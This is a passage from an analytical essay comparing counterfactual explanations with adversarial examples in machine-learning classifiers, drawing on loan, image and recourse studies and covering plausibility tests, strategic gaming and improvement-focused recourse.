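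The story of the two liars assumes that the true label belongs to the applicant. In Freiesleben's definitions it belongs to the input, and the two liars may send identical forms. Suppose 100 honest people declare €28,000 and three pets, and 60 of them repay. If the form has a true label, it is presumably "repays", because that is the best guess anyone could make from it. Approving the form is then not an error, so the applicant who invented her pets would not have made an adversarial example, even if she defaults.

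This is awkward, because Freiesleben uses her to illustrate adversarial examples, and in his story pet owners really are more likely to repay. If enough people copied her, fewer than half of the people submitting that form would repay, and the form would become adversarial even though neither it nor the model had changed. It seems better to attach the true label to the person or object that the input describes. But then no list of numbers is adversarial in itself, so the definition has to mention how the numbers were produced.

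Browne and Swift doubt that such decisions have a true label. They distinguish predictions that an outsider can check, such as a house price or the identity of a digit, from outputs that themselves determine the outcome. They say that for jobs, loans and bail, "there is no independent ground truth outside the algorithmic decision".

This is correct about approval, since the bank's decision determines who gets a loan. It is too strong if the model is supposed to predict repayment, because the bank can observe whether the people it approves repay. It doesn't learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid, and they are the people who most want an explanation. The bank's decision can also affect repayment. If it charges customers it considers risky more interest, some of them will default because of the higher payments.

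A loan decision can also be correct in more than one sense. An approval can be right because the applicant repays, yet wrong under the bank's lending rules if they don't cover pets. Someone who contests a decision may mean instead that it was unfair. Freiesleben's criterion is therefore strongest for pictures of familiar objects, where researchers mostly study attacks, and weakest for decisions about people, where they mostly study explanations.

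### Must a counterfactual be the nearest input?

Freiesleben also separates the two by their distance from the original input. A counterfactual has to be as close as possible because otherwise, he argues, it shows only that a change is sufficient for a different output, not that it is necessary. An adversarial example only has to be close, and an attacker may prefer one well past the decision boundary because, Freiesleben reports, such examples transfer better between models.

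In his example, a rejected woman receives an explanation that describes an approved man. The nearest approved input is identical except that it describes a woman. The model's output doesn't depend on gender here, but the explanation makes gender look like a cause of the rejection.

Suppose, for example, that the model approves anyone with a salary of at least €29,000 and ignores gender, coded as 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. The applicant is a woman earning €28,000, written as (28, 0) with salary in thousands. The nearest approved input is (29, 0), and the misleading explanation is (29, 1). The change of gender in (29, 1) is unnecessary, because she is still approved if it is restored to 0.

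A weaker rule than maximal closeness would exclude this explanation. Such a rule would require that moving any changed feature back towards its original value, even partway, loses the new output. The input (29, 1) violates this rule because the change in gender is unnecessary. In the pet-and-salary model, the raise and the two extra pets each satisfy it, although the raise is the smaller change under L1. The gender example therefore supports banning unnecessary changes, but gives no reason to reject a larger change in which every part is needed.

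Whether maximal closeness excludes idle changes depends on the norm. Under L∞, (29, 0) and (29, 1) are both at distance 1 from the applicant, so both are counterfactuals by Freiesleben's definition, including the one he warns against. Under L0, a salary of €90,000 is as close as one of €29,000. L1 and L2 exclude idle changes because every extra change adds to the distance.

The point about necessity has a similar weakness. The applicant who is one point short doesn't need a raise, since two more pets would also get him approved. The nearest input shows only that, if he changes nothing else, nothing less than this change would be enough. Any change whose parts are all needed shows the same thing.

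Distance is still useful for choosing among the many changes that have no unnecessary parts, but other rules are possible, and Verma and colleagues use some of them. Their diagram shows two paths across a decision boundary. One is the shortest but leaves the region of the training data, and the other is longer but stays inside it. They call both endpoints valid counterfactuals and add the penalty l to make the search prefer the longer path.

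On a strict reading of Freiesleben's definition, the longer path doesn't lead to a counterfactual. He could reply that the extra penalties define a new distance, since he agrees that a distance should reflect what is relevant in the situation. But his definition requires the distance from x to x′ to equal the distance from x′ to x. A penalty on how far x′ lies from the training data generally isn't symmetric, so he would have to relax that requirement.

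He gives error more weight than distance. He says a search that stops at a fairly close input may still give a relevant explanation, but an input that the model classifies correctly isn't an attack. This ranking seems sensible for attacks. For explanations, ruling out unnecessary changes would achieve most of what he wants from maximal closeness, and would also let a bank offer an applicant several routes to a loan.

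### Adversarial by size alone

A more recent definition drops the requirement of error altogether. Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Training*, propose a way to train models on counterfactuals, and they reuse unfinished counterfactual searches as adversarial examples. As the search moves away from x in small steps, they take the last step t at which

‖Δₜ‖∞ < ε

where Δₜ is the total change so far. The point at that step counts as adversarial because no feature has changed by ε or more. It doesn't matter whether the model's output has changed.

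The earlier model approves when 3x₁ + 4x₂ is at least 10, and the applicant is at (1, 1). If each step of the search adds (0.06, 0.08) and ε is 0.2, the search stops after two steps, because a third would bring the change in x₂ to 0.24. It returns (1.12, 1.16) as its adversarial example. The model still rejects this point, with a score of −2, so in Freiesleben's terms it isn't adversarial, or even an alternative.

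Altmeyer and colleagues say they disagree with him on this point. They say he treats adversarial examples as the subset of counterfactuals that are misclassified. This description fits his 2020 definitions better than his 2022 ones, though the later paper's discussion still describes adversarial examples as special cases of more distant misclassified counterfactuals.

For support they cite Szegedy and colleagues' phrase "imperceptible non-random perturbation", which describes the change to the image. But the same paper's description of the altered image includes misclassification, so the paper supports Freiesleben at least as well.

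The definition by size makes more sense for training. Whether the model misclassifies a point can change with every update, so if the definition required an error, the same points would keep starting and ceasing to count as adversarial. A model can also learn from a point near the boundary before it misclassifies that point. Nobody has to look up the true label of a changed point, because the method assumes that a small change leaves the original label in place.

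On this definition, an adversarial example and a counterfactual explanation can be two stages of one search. The earlier point is adversarial because it is still close to x, and the later point is a counterfactual once the model gives the target class a high enough probability. The perfect classifier would then also have adversarial examples, and it would classify all of them correctly, so Freiesleben's argument does not work against anyone who uses the term this way.

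The drawback is that "adversarial" no longer implies that anything has gone wrong. Altmeyer and colleagues choose a target class at random from those the model does not currently predict. If the model is wrong about x, the target may be the correct class, but the first steps toward it still count as adversarial.

The assumption that small changes preserve the true label can also fail. In a footnote to the 2020 version, Freiesleben describes a loan applicant aged 17 years and 364 days, whom the bank rejects but would accept three days later. The change is tiny compared with the range of ages in any bank's data, but the new decision is correct. If the bank trained its model to ignore such small differences, the model would either approve a minor or reject an adult.

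## Does plausibility separate the two?

A definition by error needs the true label, which a search algorithm doesn't have. Plausibility looks more convenient, because ordinary data already show what realistic inputs look like. The proposal is that counterfactual explanations lie on the data manifold and adversarial examples lie off it. In the formulation that Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give for image counterfactuals, the search becomes

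minimise d(x, x′) subject to h(x′) = y′ and x′ ∈ M

where M is the manifold. The only addition to the shared objective is the condition x′ ∈ M. *DifCluE* (2025), which presents a way of generating image counterfactuals, calls this requirement "realism". The matching claim about adversarial examples is common among people who study attacks. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, call it the manifold assumption.

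Checking whether an altered input lies in the manifold M does not reliably distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because counterfactual methods often produce inputs outside M and some adversarial examples lie inside it.

### Counterfactuals without support in the data

In a benchmark covering 14 counterfactual methods and 18 datasets (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, *CEL*, 2026), Wachter's method and CADEX produced the counterfactuals closest to the original input, but these could fall where real data are sparse. CADEX stands for "constrained adversarial examples", so its inventors evidently saw no conflict between the terms "counterfactual" and "adversarial example".

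In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019) asked whether a counterfactual is supported by the training data or is only an artifact of the model. They call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training point and the prediction never changes along that path, and unjustified otherwise.

Suppose a bank's model approves every salary of €29,000 or more. Because of a quirk in training, it also approves salaries between €26,000 and €26,200, although nobody in that range got a loan in the training data. An applicant earning €25,500 learns that €500 more would have been enough. Her employer raises her salary by €1,000, to €26,500, and the bank rejects her again. The counterfactual at €26,000 is unjustified, because any path from there to a real approved customer passes through salaries that the model rejects.

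Laugel and colleagues look for such pockets around an input x by finding the nearest correctly classified training point of another class and drawing a ball around x that just reaches that point. They sample many points uniformly in the ball, keep those that the model assigns to the other class, and form clusters by linking any two points within a set distance of each other. Points in the same cluster as the training point are justified. They then sample further out, layer by layer, until each remaining cluster connects to some correctly classified training point or stops growing.

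The first test used a random forest of 200 decision trees on four datasets, and also an SVM that could learn a curved boundary on one of them. A second test checked the output of three counterfactual methods on inputs for which at least a quarter of the sampled other-class points were unjustified.

| Data and model | Inputs with an unjustified point nearby | Average share of unjustified points | Justified outputs for risky inputs |
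|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 0.05% | 63–70% |
| Half-moons, forest | 37% | 7.0% | 67–83% |
| Boston housing, SVM | 29% | 6.1% | 93–100% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 16.0% | 84–100% |
| Recidivism, forest | 81% | 26.6% | 94–98% |

The average for iris is probably a misprint for 5%, because in a test set of 45, a single flower risky enough for the second test would raise the average above 0.5% on its own.

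One stray point is enough to count an input in the first column, so its figures are less alarming than they look. The figures in the last column are milder than Laugel and colleagues' conclusion that these methods are vulnerable would suggest. Picking at random among the other-class points around a risky input would give a justified point at most 75% of the time, and all three methods did clearly better than that on the housing and recidivism data. Laugel and colleagues suggest that methods which move further from x are less likely to end up in the pockets.

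Justification also differs from plausibility. A salary of €26,000 is realistic, but the counterfactual there is unjustified. Laugel and colleagues note that logistic regression never has unjustified counterfactuals, because everything on one side of a flat boundary is connected. The tilted loan model is also linear, so its nearest approved applicant, with a higher annual salary and lower monthly pay, counts as justified even though no real person could match that form.

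The test does not screen out attacks either. Laugel and colleagues report that adversarial examples also seemed to be justified in experiments that were still under way. We would expect this if the wrong class fills a large connected region right next to the data, as the long stretches of wrong predictions in earlier experiments suggested.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Checking whether an image has left the manifold requires knowing where the manifold is. Stutz and colleagues therefore built a dataset by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts. Because they generated every image from known settings, they could compute the nearest realistic image to any altered one. They also used handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and photographs of faces, for which they had to approximate the manifold.

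Stutz and colleagues began with an ordinary attack that could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the letters, the nearest realistic image to an adversarial example was almost always the original, so the attack had moved almost at right angles to the manifold of realistic images. The same was true for the digits. They explain that a well-trained network's error is low and nearly constant along the manifold, so the quickest way to raise the error is to move off the manifold.

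This confirms that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but the right angle alone is weak evidence for the explanation. The projection for letters could vary only six settings in a space of 784 pixels. A random perturbation would keep more than 99% of its length after losing the part along those six directions, so random noise would also leave the manifold almost at right angles.

Next, they searched for mistakes on the manifold by perturbing an image's latent code instead of its pixels. Each entry of the code could change by up to 0.3. For example, the attack removed the tail of an 8 and the collar of a pullover. These on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, but they existed on every dataset. Many of the faces did not look very realistic because the decoder was not good enough.

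Stutz and colleagues then trained five networks for each training set size, from 250 to 40,000 images. As the training set grew and test error fell, the on-manifold attack succeeded less often, but the ordinary attack's success rate hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are just generalisation errors, meaning mistakes on realistic inputs that were not in the training set.

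That seems right about what kind of mistake they are, but not about how common they are. Test error is the share of randomly drawn images that a network gets wrong, whereas an attack searches for a mistake close to each image. Even if a network's test error is 1%, half of all images could have a mistake nearby. The two rates rose and fell together in these experiments, though the link was weaker for clothing, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to the decoder's imperfect images.

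Moving along the manifold also brings back the problem of the true label. A small change in a latent code can turn a 5 into a 6, and a network that then answers "6" is right. Stutz and colleagues rule this out by definition. An altered image x′ with original label y is adversarial only if the model no longer outputs y and

p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other class y′

where p is the true distribution of the data. In practice, they trained a separate decoder for each class, so that a decoded 5 would stay a 5. When they used one decoder for all classes, some of the results changed their true label even though they had cut the permitted change in the code to 0.1. Training on these images made the networks slightly less accurate, since it taught them to call a real 6 a 5. The search had returned counterfactuals under the name of adversarial examples.

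The same thing can happen with current image generators. *NatADiff* (2025) uses a diffusion model to make natural-looking adversarial images by steering each picture towards the boundary with another class. The paper keeps the steering weak because stronger steering occasionally made the other class actually appear in the picture. If someone wants an image that a network mistakes for a dog, and the generator draws an actual dog, the attack has failed because the network's label is correct, although the image is a decent counterfactual.

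### Realistic as what?

The 8 without its tail is a realistic image, but not a realistic example of whatever digit the network took it for. Plausibility in the sense that matters to an explanation is resemblance to real inputs of the new class, which is more than lying somewhere on the manifold. Bayes' rule shows how much more:

p(y′ | x′) / p(y | x′) = [p(x′ | y′) / p(x′ | y)] × [p(y′) / p(y)]

If the two classes are equally common, x′ is more typical of the new class than of the old one exactly when the new label is more likely to be the true one. A score that compares the two classes well can therefore separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. But it does so by estimating the true label with a statistical model fitted to labelled data, so it still relies on the criterion of error.

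A realism score alone is unlikely to separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples, because a tiny perturbation leaves an image very close to the original, which is real. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) measures plausibility by distance from a reference population. If that population includes the original image, the distance can't exceed the size of the perturbation, so the smallest attacks get the best scores. *CONFEX* (2025) uses the local outlier factor, which checks whether a point's surroundings are unusually empty, and *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) uses the error an autoencoder makes in reproducing the input. How well either measure separates counterfactuals from adversarial examples depends on its training data.

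Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021), in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, tested several scores on images. They compared Wachter's method, which makes tiny changes that people can barely interpret, with a generative method of their own that makes larger and more realistic ones. The scores were:

- Distance, the sum of the L1 and L2 norms of the change.
- IM1, which divides the error of an autoencoder trained on the new class by the error of one trained on the old class.
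- IM2, which compares the new-class autoencoder's output with that of an autoencoder trained on all classes.
- FID, short for Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a whole set of altered images with real ones, using statistics of a network's internal activations.
- The oracle score, the share of altered images to which a separately trained classifier gives the same class as the model.

Lower is better for all except the oracle score.

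| Score | Digits, Wachter | Digits, generative | Faces, Wachter | Faces, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 16 | 99 | 147 | 684 |
| IM1 | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| IM2 × 100 | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| FID | 50 | 91 | 206 | 98 |
| Oracle | 73% | 93% | 83% | 90% |

The tiny changes always score better on distance. They also score better on FID for digits but not for faces, and on IM1 and IM2 for faces but not for digits, though on faces the differences in IM1 and IM2 are so small that Hvilshøj and colleagues regard those two scores as uninformative. IM1 comes closest to the ratio in Bayes' rule, but it fails on faces, presumably because the autoencoders for faces with and without makeup reproduce any face about equally well. IM2 also gave an almost black image a better score than a legible 8.

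Only the oracle score ranked the generative method first on both datasets.

### What a second classifier adds

The oracle score relies on tiny adversarial changes being specific to one model. A change that exploits a quirk of one network's weights should not change another network's classification, while both networks should classify a real 5 as a 5. But adversarial examples often transfer between models. In the table, the second classifier still accepted most of Wachter's tiny changes.

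The result also depends heavily on the second classifier. When Hvilshøj and colleagues rescaled the same altered digits and trained a new oracle for the new scale, agreement on Wachter's images dropped from 73% to 48%. For data with several labels per image, they propose checking each label with its own classifier. For example, adding makeup to a face may reasonably change the answer for "wearing lipstick" but not for "smiling".

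Bender and colleagues used a second classifier to show that realism isn't enough to separate counterfactuals from adversarial examples. They argue that a model's output can have accidental bumps along the manifold as well as away from it, so the smallest realistic change may just exploit a bump. For each model, they trained a copy from a different random start to imitate the original, then measured how many of the counterfactuals that changed the original's output also changed the copy's. ACE, DiME and FastDiME are existing methods that use a diffusion model to keep images realistic, and SCE is Bender and colleagues' own method.

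| Task | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling or not | 98% | 91% | 78% | 93% |
| Blond or not | 80% | 64% | 52% | 98% |
| Smiling, with a planted copyright tag | 56% | 12% | 15% | 100% |
| Benign or malignant tissue | 29% | 45% | 60% | 100% |

The results for the existing methods are strong evidence against using realism to separate the two, since in some tasks most of their counterfactuals worked on only one set of weights. Realism does help, though, since SCE's rate on a synthetic dataset of grey squares fell from 96% to 41% without its diffusion model. SCE's lead over the other methods is less convincing, because it searches on a smoothed imitation of the original model and is then tested on another imitation.

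Bender and colleagues call this measure the non-adversarial rate, but it doesn't measure error. In the third task, the researchers had added a copyright tag that correlated with smiling in the training data. A counterfactual that changes only the tag could change the output of both the original classifier and its copy, and so count as non-adversarial. By Freiesleben's definition it would be adversarial, because the person's expression hasn't changed. Testing a second classifier can show that a change works on only one model, but two classifiers that learned the same shortcut will make the same mistake. *NatADiff* reports that its adversarial images transfer well between models, so many of them would probably count as non-adversarial too.

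Some evaluations now use a second classifier. *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors* (2025) extends the idea to models that output a number, such as a person's age, by measuring how much a second model's prediction differs from the first's. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) instead uses vision-language models, which take both images and text, in place of human judges.

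For tabular data the practice is less common, and none of the four properties in Furman and colleagues' benchmark involves a second classifier. They measure whether the output changed, how far the input moved, how many features changed, and how probable the result is among inputs of the new class. The explained model assigns the classes used in the last measure, so an input scores well if it resembles others that the model already puts in the new class. This limits the measure's ability to expose adversarial examples. Suppose a bank's model wrongly approves people who earn €28,000 and have three pets. Those people become part of the "approved" data, so an applicant with the same income and one pet gets a good plausibility score by inventing two more.

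### Four kinds of altered input

All four combinations of plausible or implausible input and correct or incorrect classification occur. "Plausible" here means that the input lies on the data manifold, which is the weaker sense used in the original proposal.

| | The new output is correct | The new output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Plausible** | A 6 redrawn as a legible 5, which the network reads as a 5 | An 8 without its tail, which the network reads as another digit |
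| **Implausible** | The redrawn 5 with faint static over it, which the network still reads as a 5 | A photograph with added noise that AlexNet labels "ostrich" |

Wachter and colleagues' formula and DeepFool's definition of an adversarial perturbation both cover all four cases in the table, since neither refers to the manifold or the true label. Counterfactual researchers who require realism count only the top row as counterfactuals. Those who define adversarial examples by error, as Freiesleben does, count only the right-hand column as adversarial, though most attacks on images produce the noisy photographs in the bottom row. Inputs with no true label, such as a form listing 0.4 pets, do not fit in the table.

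Under the stricter usage in each field, the redrawn 5 is only a counterfactual and the ostrich is only an adversarial example. The 8 without its tail is both. The 5 with static over it is neither, although a search for either could return it.

For loans, the cases that count as both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples include the form with two invented pets, sent by someone who will default. A bank can't filter it out by checking for realism, because plenty of honest applicants have three pets. If Stutz and colleagues' results carry over, more training data would make such cases rarer but would do little about the noisy photographs.

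## When does following a counterfactual explanation amount to gaming the model?

A bank that checks its forms can catch an applicant who falsely claims to own two pets, but not one who buys them. Her form is true and the bank approves her, yet she is no more likely to repay than before. *Strategic Classification* (2015), which treats classification as a game between the designer of a classifier and the people being classified, calls this kind of behaviour "gaming". It involves no lie and breaks no rule, but it gives someone an advantage that the designer didn't intend.

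A person can change a model's decision by changing the outcome the model is meant to predict, for example by paying off debts that would have made a new loan hard to repay. She can also change only what the model measures, such as an irrelevant entry on a form. This second kind of change has the structure of an adversarial example, even if she is honest, because it changes the model's input and output without affecting whether she would repay the loan.

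### A debt and a landline

Suppose half of a bank's applicants have old debts and half, independently, lead settled lives. Someone with debts and an unsettled life repays with probability 0.3. Being free of debt adds 0.3 to that probability, and so does being settled. The bank asks applicants about their debts but can't ask whether they are settled. It also asks whether they have a landline telephone, which 90% of settled people and 10% of the others have. The telephone itself has no effect on repayment.

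Among people with a landline, 90% are settled, which adds 0.27 to their average chance of repaying. Among people without one, it adds 0.03. The best possible prediction from the form is therefore

P(repay) = 0.33 + 0.30 × (no debts) + 0.24 × (landline)

and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.5. An applicant with debts and no landline has these options:

| What she does | Cost | Model's estimate | Her real chance of repaying |
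|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €0 | 0.33 (rejected) | 0.33 |
| Gets a landline | €100 | 0.57 (approved) | 0.33 |
| Pays off her debts | €4,000 | 0.63 (approved) | 0.63 |

Each change alters one entry from 0 to 1, so the two changes are the same size under every norm, but any sensible measure of effort favours the landline. The counterfactual that takes the least effort therefore gets her the loan and leaves her as likely to default as before. The model's predictions are right on average for people who have landlines for the usual reasons, but wrong for people who got one because the bank's explanation mentioned it. The model makes this error even though it has no tilted boundary and hasn't overfitted.

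### Gaming and improvement, defined

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) formally separated gaming from improvement in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. They use a structural causal model, in which an equation computes each variable from its direct causes and some random noise. An action replaces one of these equations with a fixed value. Getting a landline sets the landline variable to 1 and changes nothing else except the bank's score, whereas paying off a debt also changes repayment, because debt appears in the equation for repayment.

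They assume that each person chooses the action with the greatest benefit after subtracting its cost. The improvement that a classifier f brings about is

I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

where Y is the outcome and E is the average over the population. If I(f) is positive, f encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming. The bank rejects a quarter of its applicants. If they all get landlines, I(f) is 0. If they all pay off their debts, it is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075, so 7.5 more applicants in every hundred would repay. The definition is slightly too broad, since a classifier that nobody responds to also counts as encouraging gaming.

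It can be hard to tell whether an action is gaming. Miller and colleagues describe a software company whose hiring model rewards contributions to open-source projects. An applicant who contributes more to please the model becomes better at the job if contributing teaches people to program, but not if skilled programmers simply tend to contribute more. Data on past applicants may fit both explanations.

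A model that uses no causal features can still encourage improvement. Suppose training raises skill, skill raises contributions, and the hiring model uses only contributions. In one version of Miller and colleagues' example, raising contributions alone by one unit has a cost of 1, but raising both training and contributions by one unit has a cost of only 0.5. Applicants then do best by raising both, so they become more skilled even though the model does not use training. Predicting gaming therefore requires knowing the cost of each action as well as which features are causal.

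Miller and colleagues add that "gaming" usually expresses a moral judgement from the viewpoint of whoever runs the system. People may have good reason to game a model that should not be used to judge them.

### Advice that aims at the outcome

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) builds the distinction between gaming and real improvement into the search. It defines "acceptance" as a favourable model output, "improvement" as a favourable real outcome, and gaming as acceptance without improvement. In the paper's example, a hospital turns away visitors who a model predicts are likely to have Covid. Cough drops may suppress a visitor's symptoms and get them in, but only something like vaccination lowers their risk of infection.

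Their method looks for the cheapest action a that makes improvement likely enough:

minimise cost(a, x) subject to P(Y = 1 after a | x) ≥ γ

With γ = 0.6, the applicant with debts and no landline can meet the condition only by paying off her debts. With γ = 0.7, the method produces no recommendation for her, because nothing she can do raises her chance above 0.63.

The bank's model doesn't appear in this condition, so acceptance needs a separate argument. If the model's scores remain accurate after the action, their average equals the chance of improvement, which is at least γ. An accepted person scores at most 1 and a rejected person at most the threshold t. If η is the probability of acceptance, then γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t, and so

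η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the chance of acceptance is at least 90%. With γ = 0.63, the guaranteed minimum drops to 26%, although the bank in the example would accept everyone who paid off their debts.

König and colleagues tested the method on simulated people, since nobody can observe what would have happened if a real person had acted differently. They ran each of four settings ten times with 200 people. The table compares ordinary counterfactual explanations with the version of their method that predicts effects for each individual, at γ = 0.95. "Refit" is the share of people whom other models with similar accuracy, fitted to the same data, would also accept.

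| Setting | Counterfactual: improved | Refit | Cost | ICR: improved | Refit | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three features, all causes | 41% | 60% | 3.08 | 95% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Three features, one an effect | 17% | 67% | 2.28 | 96% | 98% | 3.32 |
| Programming skill | 0% | 76% | 1.34 | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | 0% | 100% | 0.60 | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

In the programming setting, following the counterfactuals meant polishing a profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and none of the applicants became more skilled. Following the improvement-focused method meant getting a degree or work experience. Where every feature was a cause of the outcome, gaming was impossible, but only 41% of people improved, because a counterfactual stops just past the threshold, where about half of people have the good outcome.

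The refitted models accepted at least 60% of the people who had followed a counterfactual, and all of them in the Covid setting. These results are milder than the paper's claim that other models are unlikely to accept people who follow such advice. The costs are also partly a matter of choice, because the formula for the programming setting gives one step up in education 50,000 times the cost of one more code submission. Improvement can also cost slightly less than following a counterfactual, as it did with γ = 0.75 in the setting with one effect, where 77% improved at an average cost of 2.16.

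The simulations also gave the method the correct causal model, so they show how well it works for someone who already knows what causes what. They don't show how badly it does with a mistaken model.

### After the bank retrains

Following advice takes time. Freiesleben points out that someone who needs five years to reach the recommended salary will also be five years older, and by then the bank may reject her for her age or use a different model. The advice itself can also cause the model to change.

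Suppose everyone whom the bank rejected gets a landline. The group with debts and a landline doubles in size. The original members repay 57% of the time and the newcomers 33%, so the average is 45%, and a retrained model rejects the whole group, including people who had landlines all along. This happens once about two in five of the rejected applicants get a landline. If the rejected applicants pay off their debts instead, they join a group that repays 63% of the time, and their own repayment rate rises to match, so the retrained model still approves them.

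König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, studied this effect in general. They call a recourse method performatively valid if the best retrained model still accepts everyone the original model would accept after they follow the advice. This must hold no matter how much of the new training data comes from people who followed the advice. Assuming no hidden common causes, they prove that validity can fail only if the recommended action changes an effect of the outcome, as polishing a GitHub profile does, or if effects of the outcome influence who gets which recommendation.

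Even advice to change a cause can fail if the model also uses effects of the outcome it predicts. In one of their examples, half of applicants have a degree, and 55% of them are qualified for a job, compared with 45% of the rest. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but among the others only the qualified are. The model rejects people with neither a degree nor GitHub activity and advises them to get a degree. Only 18% of those who get one become qualified, because their inactivity was a sign of low independence, which a degree doesn't change. When these new degree holders make up a fifth of the data used for retraining, the share of qualified people among all degree holders falls from 55% to 43%, and the retrained model rejects everyone with a degree.

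If a 50% chance of success were required, the individual version of improvement-focused recourse wouldn't give this advice, because it would estimate these applicants' chance at 18%. The version that uses only group averages would give it, because 55% of people would be qualified if they had a degree. König and colleagues also prove that advice to change only causes stays valid under certain assumptions about the noise that many common models satisfy.

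In their experiments, a third of the data for retraining came from people who had followed the advice. In a setting based on college admissions, acceptance among those people fell by nearly 80% for counterfactual explanations. It fell as much for causal recourse, an earlier method by Karimi and colleagues that respects causal links between features but still aims only at acceptance. The improvement-focused method's acceptance rates didn't change in any setting. But every setting had just one cause and one effect, and the researchers made the effect easier to change than the cause. The experiments show how much damage gaming can do when it is easier than improving, but give little evidence of how often that is the case.

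*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) also studies models that keep learning from people's responses, and separately tracks how an action changes the features and how it changes the outcome. One of its models of behaviour requires the predicted score to improve by a set amount. A landline would satisfy that requirement too, so "improvement" in this literature doesn't always mean that anything other than the score has got better.

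### Where would the causal knowledge come from?

The main objection to improvement-focused advice is that it requires knowing which features cause the outcome, and the data that a bank uses for prediction usually can't show this. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier that encourages improvement is at least as hard as discovering causes. Suppose someone had a procedure that, for any outcome and any assumption about how hard each feature is to change, either designed such a classifier or reported that none exists. To find out whether A causes B or B causes A, they could name B as the outcome and specify that people can change only A. The procedure would design a classifier if A causes B, given the mild assumption that some change in A raises B, and would report that none exists if B causes A. Using the procedure once per link would reveal the direction of every link in the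 causal model.

König and colleagues accept in their 2022 paper that complete causal models are rarely available. Their group-average version needs only a diagram of what causes what and the assumption that no hidden factor affects more than one variable, which is hard to test. The landline example violates this assumption, since being settled affects both landlines and repayment. They reply that guiding action without causal knowledge is impossible anyway. This is right if the goal is improvement, but too strong for someone who wants only this loan from this bank this month. A plain counterfactual can show her how to get it, provided that changing one entry doesn't change the others.

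A more practical reply is that gaming can supply the missing knowledge. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers a decision-maker who doesn't know which features matter and learns this from how people respond. The bank could announce that landlines count, approve the people who then get one, and see that they repay 33% of the time instead of 57%. It would learn that the telephone is only a sign of something else, but two-thirds of those borrowers would default. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) lists such methods, including one that uses published classifiers as natural experiments, and notes that the methods work only for predicting numbers, not classes.

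A little knowledge of causes is often enough to rule out a suggested change. A loan officer who knows nothing else about the causes of default can be fairly sure that telephones aren't among them, and can remove them from the advice.

### An attack through the least relevant features

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, used the same kind of judgement for an attack. Anyone can look at a photograph and notice that someone has altered it, but only an expert can judge a loan application, and an expert will mostly check the entries that seem to matter. So the attacker should leave income alone and change something like the number of pets. Their attack, LowProFool, minimises

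loss(x + r, t) + λ‖v ⊙ r‖

where r is the perturbation, t is now the desired class, and v ⊙ r multiplies each feature's change by that feature's importance to an expert. Changes to important features are therefore expensive. Recourse that aims at improvement needs roughly the opposite weights, which make it expensive or impossible to change anything that doesn't affect the outcome.

They attacked neural networks trained on four credit datasets and compared the results with DeepFool's. The lengths in the table are averages over successful attacks.

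| Data | LowProFool success | Length (DeepFool) | Weighted length (DeepFool) |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 94% | 0.34 (0.21) | 0.039 (0.076) |
| Default Credit Card | 86% | 0.06 (0.02) | 0.002 (0.005) |
| Australian Credit | 97% | 0.71 (0.50) | 0.210 (0.263) |
| Lending Club | 94% | 0.12 (0.11) | 0.014 (0.024) |

LowProFool's changes were larger than DeepFool's but fell more on features with low weights. DeepFool succeeded almost every time. The attack treated whole-number features as continuous and dropped unordered categories, so some of its altered applications may contain values that no applicant could enter.

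Freiesleben describes the attack as based on which features experts find irrelevant, but Ballet and colleagues didn't consult experts. They set each feature's weight from its correlation with the outcome. In the landline example, repayment has a correlation of 0.31 with being free of debt and 0.24 with having a landline, so the attack would treat the telephone as nearly as important as the debts, which a loan officer would probably dispute. Correlation is least suitable for strong predictors that aren't causes, such as the symptoms in the Covid example, because the attack would avoid the features most worth gaming. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) notes that nobody had compared this measure of imperceptibility, or others proposed for tabular data, with human judgement.

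Freiesleben nevertheless sees the attack as a first step towards defining error without looking up true labels. He suggests that adversarial examples are small changes to causally irrelevant features that unjustly affect the prediction. By this definition, the landline is adversarial whether or not the applicant happens to repay. The definition also gives the same result for two people who tell the same lie, unlike one based on each person's true label.

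The definition depends heavily on the word "unjustly". Suppose an applicant has had a landline for years, but a clerk recorded that she had none. Correcting the record changes only a causally irrelevant feature and reverses the decision, but the new decision is justified because people like her repay 57% of the time. Whether the reversal is unjust depends on how the entry came to change, which a list of irrelevant features doesn't include. The definition also misses errors that involve causes. If the model wrongly approves a narrow range of low salaries, a small raise into that range changes a cause of repayment and still produces a bad approval.

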